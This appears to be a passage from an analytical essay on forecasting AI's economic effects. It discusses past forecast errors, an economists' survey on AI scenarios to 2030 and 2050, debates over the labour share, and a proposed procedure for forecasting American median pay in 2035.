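| Capability, 2022 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Too cautious |
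| Productivity, early 2025 | Programmers save 24 to 39% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer | Too optimistic, though later tools probably save time |
| Jobs, 2016 | Stop training radiologists | About 10% more radiologists | Too gloomy about jobs |
| Gaps between workers, early experiments | Novices gain most | Young workers' employment 19% behind in exposed jobs | Too hopeful for novices, cause disputed |
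| Jobs, 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs could go in 1 to 5 years | Little displacement by late 2026 | Too early to score |

This pattern would arise if forecasters gave too little weight to the steps between a technology's capabilities and its economic effects. Hospitals were slow to take up image-reading software even though it did well in tests. Danish firms reorganised work around chatbots, but two years after ChatGPT appeared the tools had not measurably changed average pay. However, the two most recent capability and productivity tests used different kinds of forecaster, so the contrast does not come from one group holding both views.

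The sizes of the errors are harder to compare, since a probability of 2.3 per cent and an error of 43 minutes have no common unit. One rough yardstick is how well a forecaster would have done by assuming no change. That assumption would have failed completely on the olympiad. In METR's first trial it would have been off by 19 minutes on a 100-minute task, less than half the programmers' error and a third of the economists'. It would have been within 2 per cent on average pay in Denmark and 10 per cent out on the number of radiologists. The only large change in jobs it would have missed was among young workers in exposed occupations.

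The comparison favors capability forecasters more than it appears to, because the tournament recorded everyone's answers in advance, whereas people remember Hinton's remark because it failed. Even so, someone in 2022 who knew that AI would reach the gold standard within three years would probably have predicted heavier job losses by 2026 than the payroll data show.

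## Forecasting who gains from advanced AI

Any forecast of AI's economic effects combines a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do with a forecast of how the economy will respond. When the combined forecast fails, it is hard to tell which part was wrong. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two parts separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

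Everyone gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- Rapid: AI does better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

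The descriptions cover what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how many firms use it. On average the economists gave the slow scenario 39 per cent, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. They then forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming each scenario. Their median answers were:

| Measure | Recent figure | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, after rapid progress |
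|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Median household income, 2023 dollars | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even if AI advanced rapidly, the economists expected nothing without precedent in American history. US output grew faster than 3.5 per cent a year after the Second World War, and the richest tenth last held 80 per cent of wealth in 1939. Many of the economists pointed out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of the forecast fall in labour force participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports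 that the economists were already more pessimistic about participation than the Congressional Budget Office, which projects 62.2 per cent for 2050.

These answers look stranger when combined. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected output per hour to grow by 3.2 per cent a year in the late 2020s and 4.0 per cent a year in the late 2040s. At an average of 3.6 per cent, output per hour would be 2.4 times as high after 25 years. Even with a labour share of 45 per cent, average hourly pay would nearly double, and pay per adult would rise by about 70 per cent after allowing for lower participation. Yet they expected median household income to rise by only 24 per cent.

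If consumer prices outpaced output prices as they did after 2000, that would explain part of the difference. To explain the rest, median pay would have to grow about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than average pay, which is near the top of the range the Economic Policy Institute has measured for past decades. So either the economists expect pay inequality to widen quickly for a generation, or they answered each question without checking it against the others. We can't tell which from the medians of separate questions.

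### Where the experts disagree

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread:

1. Each economist gave a low, middle and high estimate for an outcome, both overall and assuming rapid progress.
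2. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each set of estimates. Using the economist's own probability of rapid progress, they worked out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid.
3. They pooled everyone's distributions and calculated the total variance.
4. They divided it according to whether it came from one person's uncertainty or from differences between people, and whether it concerned AI's effects or its arrival.

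The table gives the result for 2050, as percentages of the total variance:

| Outcome | Own uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about arrival | Disagreement about arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 75.3 | 19.4 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Participation | 56.7 | 39.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Median household income | 67.9 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | 79.0 | 19.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

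Economists disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive, and most of them were very unsure of their own answers. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 per cent. Rapid progress adds about 0.9 points to their growth forecast for the late 2020s, so moving from 7 to 20 per cent changes the overall forecast by only about 0.12 points. But the middle half of overall forecasts ran from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent, a much wider range than differences over the chance of rapid progress can explain.

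The split probably understates disagreement about AI itself. Karger and colleagues asked for high and low estimates only overall and for rapid progress, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who gives the slow scenario a probability of 60 per cent instead of 17 would lower the growth forecast by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the method counts that difference as disagreement about effects.

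The scenarios also stop at 2030. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who appears to have taken part, expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. Two people could agree about 2030 but imagine completely different machines in 2050, and the method would again treat their difference as a dispute about economics. The forecasts for 2030 are less open to this objection, and disagreement about effects was by far the larger part there too.

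None of this measures accuracy, because forecasters can agree and still be wrong, as most were in 2022 when they gave AI little chance of winning an olympiad gold medal. The first results will come in 2030, and researchers will then be able to score only the conditional forecasts for the scenario that happened. The economists are also a small, self-selected group, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The study does show that better information about AI's economic effects would help more than better information about its capabilities. Even if forecasters knew exactly what AI could do in 2030, most of their disagreement about participation and incomes would remain.

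### Whether past patterns still apply

Most of the economists reasoned from history, in which machines have raised wages in the long run. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks that pattern may not continue. In his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he says that land was the scarce input for most of history and people were easily replaced. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input, and AI could end that by letting firms reproduce labour. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes his warning that labour may become "optional for the economy".

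The bargaining formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, a worker who could earn 50 elsewhere was paid 62. If an AI system can do the same work for 40, the employer will not pay a person more than 40, however strong the worker's position was before. Other employers can buy the same system, so the worker can no longer earn 50 elsewhere either, unless they can do something AI cannot. Each later fall in the price of AI further lowers the most an employer will pay. In the formal model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages also fall for workers whom AI can replace, while they keep pace with output for people who make final goods and rise faster than output for people who build AI or work alongside it.

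In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that hammers lose value when there are too few hands to use them. Because labour and capital have needed each other, accumulating capital has lowered its return and raised wages. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, supports this for the United States, putting the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. They argue that once robots can build and run other robots, the elasticity will exceed 1 and capital's share of income will rise towards 100 per cent.

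Income would then depend on ownership. The American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. It appears to be above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, and 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022. According to Fortune (2026), the economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a similar endpoint, in which labour's share of income falls to almost nothing and most income goes to the owners of computers.

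Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 per cent. Investors keep adding machines only while the return compensates them for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent a year, and for the value the machines lose. Fast progress increases that loss by making last year's AI obsolete. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value each year, investors need a return of about 34 per cent, and they may stop adding machines while labour still earns a good deal. Albrecht thinks capital could take 50 to 70 per cent of income in this case. The economists in Karger's survey were close to this view, since their labour share of 45 per cent leaves 55 per cent for capital.

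Average pay can rise even as the labour share falls. In a model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above 1. It lowers the wage only when the elasticity is above 1 ÷ *α*, where *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If *α* is a third, an elasticity between 1 and 3 means that average pay rises while workers receive a shrinking share of output. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the United States is now in this position, although pay could still fall in some industries.

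Another reply concerns work that people want other people to do. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, now director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argues that spending will move to a "relational sector", where the person doing the work is part of what the customer buys. He tested this with art prints. Buyers offered much more for a unique print by a person than for one by AI, but much less for the human print when there were 500 copies. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson is similarly hopeful about human-made content, though he concedes this may be wishful thinking.

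Trammell has shown that the effect could be surprisingly strong. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people who value machine-made goods (*K*) up to ten times as much as human services (*L*):

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

The prices of human services and machine goods depend on the value of one more unit of each. If each person has one unit of human services, these take 9 per cent of spending when there is one unit of machine goods, 52 per cent when there are five, and 99 per cent when there are ten. Their share rises because machine goods become so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing.

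Trammell still expects the labour share to fall. People keep inventing new things for machines to make, and countries at war or companies in court can always use more of whatever helps them beat a rival. Time is limited too, so an hour at a concert is an hour not spent on something that machines may do better. In a conversation with Patel and Imas, he imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia who expected people to tire of horses and yurts and spend everything on singers. That forecast would have been wrong because people found other things to buy.

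Evidence from computing supports both sides. Prices fell so fast that computing's share of the economy shrank, even as the number of transistors grew enormously. But Patel points out that an H100, a chip widely used for AI, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago. Trammell adds that no product has yet been completely automated, so past data contain no example of the case he is worried about. Even in American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the value once the whole supply chain is counted.

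The political response is equally uncertain. Imas cites the political scientist Andy Hall's observation that a two-point rise in unemployment can change politics completely, and governments acted quickly during the pandemic. Slow job losses may not bring a similar response. Automating the work of American telephone operators took about twenty years from 1920, and many operators ended up in worse-paid jobs. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would be easier because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but harder because owners can move capital abroad to avoid tax.

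History is therefore a reasonable guide only as long as AI leaves some necessary tasks to people. Nobody knows how much extra customers will pay to have a human do the work, or how soon they will tire of what machines make. Imas says economists have hardly begun to collect data on either question.

### How two different economies can pay workers the same

Suppose the labour share starts at 58 per cent. By the pay identity, average real pay after ten years depends on the growth of output per hour and on the labour share at the end:

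| Growth of output per hour | Labour share stays at 58% | Labour share falls to 48% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Pay rises 22% | Pay rises 1% |
| 4% a year | Pay rises 48% | Pay rises 22% |

If the economy grows 2% a year for ten years and the labour share stays the same, pay rises by about 22%. Pay rises by about the same amount if growth is 4% a year and the labour share falls from 58% to 48%. A forecaster who expected the first outcome would look right about pay if the second happened, despite being wrong about both growth and the labour share.

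If an hour's work initially produces $100 and workers get $58 of it, owners get $42. After ten years of slow growth, workers get about $71 and owners $51. After ten years of fast growth in which workers' share falls, workers again get about $71 but owners get $77. Owners' income rises by 22 per cent in the first case and 83 per cent in the second. The debate about taxes would probably be very different in the second case, and that would affect later pay.

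In the same example, with output per hour growing 4 per cent a year, average pay would be lower after ten years only if the labour share had dropped below 39 per cent. The official American share took 54 years to fall by about eleven points, so a drop this fast would need something like the change that Korinek and Trammell describe. Much less would be enough to hold down median pay.

### A procedure for forecasting who gains

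Each explanation for past misses suggests something a forecaster can do differently.

1. Forecast each link separately: capability, cost, adoption, productivity, and the division of the gains. This follows from the view that scoring creates much of the gap, because an early mistake spoils every later forecast. Separate forecasts show which link failed. They also expose answers that do not fit together, such as the survey's forecasts of productivity and household income.

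2. Make the forecast conditional on named institutional changes. The bargaining view supports this most directly. "If workers become stronger" is too vague to score, whereas "if Congress indexes the federal minimum wage to average pay by 2030" can be checked. Karger and colleagues did this for six policies. One would guarantee everyone a job at $15 an hour, which would give every worker a new outside option. The economists expected it to raise participation more than any other policy, but put the chance of Congress adopting it by the end of 2026 below 1 per cent.

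3. Give ranges for substitution and bargaining power. The market view supports the range for substitution, since the estimated elasticity between graduates and other workers rose from 2.5 to 6.0 within a few decades. For AI, a range that runs from below 1 to above 3 covers cases in which the labour share rises, cases in which it falls while pay rises, and cases in which both fall. The bargaining view supports a similar range for the worker's share of the surplus. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complains that people debating AI's economic future often leave key assumptions unstated, and a range at least puts them on paper.

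4. Fix in advance the official series that will settle each forecast. This answers the sceptic's complaint that graders can choose a convenient measure afterwards. Exposure to AI has five competing measures that give different results, as Fortune (2026) reports. The labour share is no safer. The economists' median forecast for the start of 2030 was 54.3 per cent, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics already put the share at 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, corrects the figures for the recent surge in customs duties and finds no decline since ChatGPT appeared. The same forecast could fail on one series and pass on the other.

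5. Update when laws, contracts or ownership change. Both the bargaining and market views support this, because power and elasticities move. A union contract that limits the use of AI matters, and so does a rise in the number of households that own shares. Imas would rather have prediction markets, which combine many people's estimates and change daily, than individual economists' forecasts. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Empiricrafting makes a similar case for markets with serious money in them.

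### American median pay in 2035

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how much more the median American worker will earn in 2035 than in 2025, after inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes inflation-adjusted median weekly earnings for full-time employees, so the forecaster can specify that series now and later compare the averages for the two years.

The AI scenarios take their starting values from the survey's forecasts for 2030 and 2050. The productivity and labour share figures below are linear interpolations between those forecasts. The table also assumes that consumer prices rise half a percentage point a year faster than output prices, as they did after 2000. The table's last two columns use the slowest and fastest past rates at which pay inequality widened the gap between productivity and median pay, 0.29 and 1.09 percentage points a year.

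| AI progress | Growth of output per hour | Labour share in 2035 | Median pay, inequality widens slowly | Median pay, inequality widens fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% a year | 54% | +10% | +2% |
| Moderate | 2.6% a year | 53% | +14% | +5% |
| Rapid | 3.3% a year | 50% | +16% | +7% |
| Rapid, with workers easily replaced | 3.3% a year | 40% | −8% | −15% |

The two inequality columns represent different institutional conditions. The slower rate might apply if Congress raises the minimum wage and keeps it in line with average pay, and union membership stops falling. The faster rate might apply if neither happens and firms keep outsourcing their low-paid work. A forecaster should state that matching these conditions to these rates is a judgement.

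In the first three rows, the median changes by about five or six points between slow and rapid AI, and by eight or nine between the two inequality columns. On these assumptions, a forecaster would learn more from knowing the next decade's labour policy than from knowing which of the three scenarios will happen. In the fourth row, the labour share falls in ten years to the level that the survey's AI experts expected only by 2050, so rapid progress becomes the worst outcome for the median worker instead of the best.

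If the forecaster uses the economists' probabilities and treats the two inequality rates as equally likely, the average forecast is a rise of about 8 per cent. Giving the fourth row a one-in-four chance within the rapid scenario lowers that average by less than a percentage point, but it also adds a chance of about 3.5 per cent that median pay falls sharply, which the average alone does not show.

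The forecast already needs updating. The moderate row assumes a labour share of 53 per cent in 2035, but the Bureau's figure had reached that level by autumn 2026. If the share falls another 2.5 points, the rise in the moderate row shrinks to about 9 per cent with inequality widening slowly, and to zero with it widening fast. Prakken's correction for customs duties is a reason to make only part of that change until the figures settle.

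### Where the procedure would fail

Median earnings cover only people with jobs, so they can rise when employment falls. According to Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that American employment will be 4 per cent lower by 2035, which differs strikingly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. If the lost jobs were all badly paid, median earnings would rise even if nobody's pay did, because the middle worker would now be someone who used to rank slightly higher. Forecasts of pay should therefore be accompanied by forecasts of employment.

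The links are not independent. AI that quickly raised output per hour would probably also make workers easier to replace and change what voters demand, so multiplying separate probabilities would make extreme outcomes look too unlikely. Forecasting within scenarios reduces this problem, but only if the scenarios are right. The economists' scenarios bundled programming with robotics, but many respondents expected programming to advance faster.

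Forecasters cannot condition on an institution that nobody has thought of. A forecaster in 1928 could have listed possible changes to tariffs and taxes and still missed the Wagner Act and the growth of unions that followed it. A warning that median pay will fall by 15 per cent could also prompt Congress to change the law, as the Social Security trustees' 1982 warning did.

The ranges for substitution come from economies in which people did some of the work behind every product. If Trammell is right that full automation is a break with the past, the true value could lie outside any reasonable range drawn from that evidence. A few of the survey's respondents gave a fall of 100 per cent as their low estimate for output in 2050 because they thought AI might destroy civilisation.

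Finally, pay could stop being a good measure of who gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares ways to share the gains as AI goes from being a tool to replacing people in some essential tasks and then in all of them. By the last stage, most income would come from ownership or public payments. A correct forecast of median pay would then be little help in judging how the median household lived, and forecasters would have to predict who owns the machines and what the government pays out.
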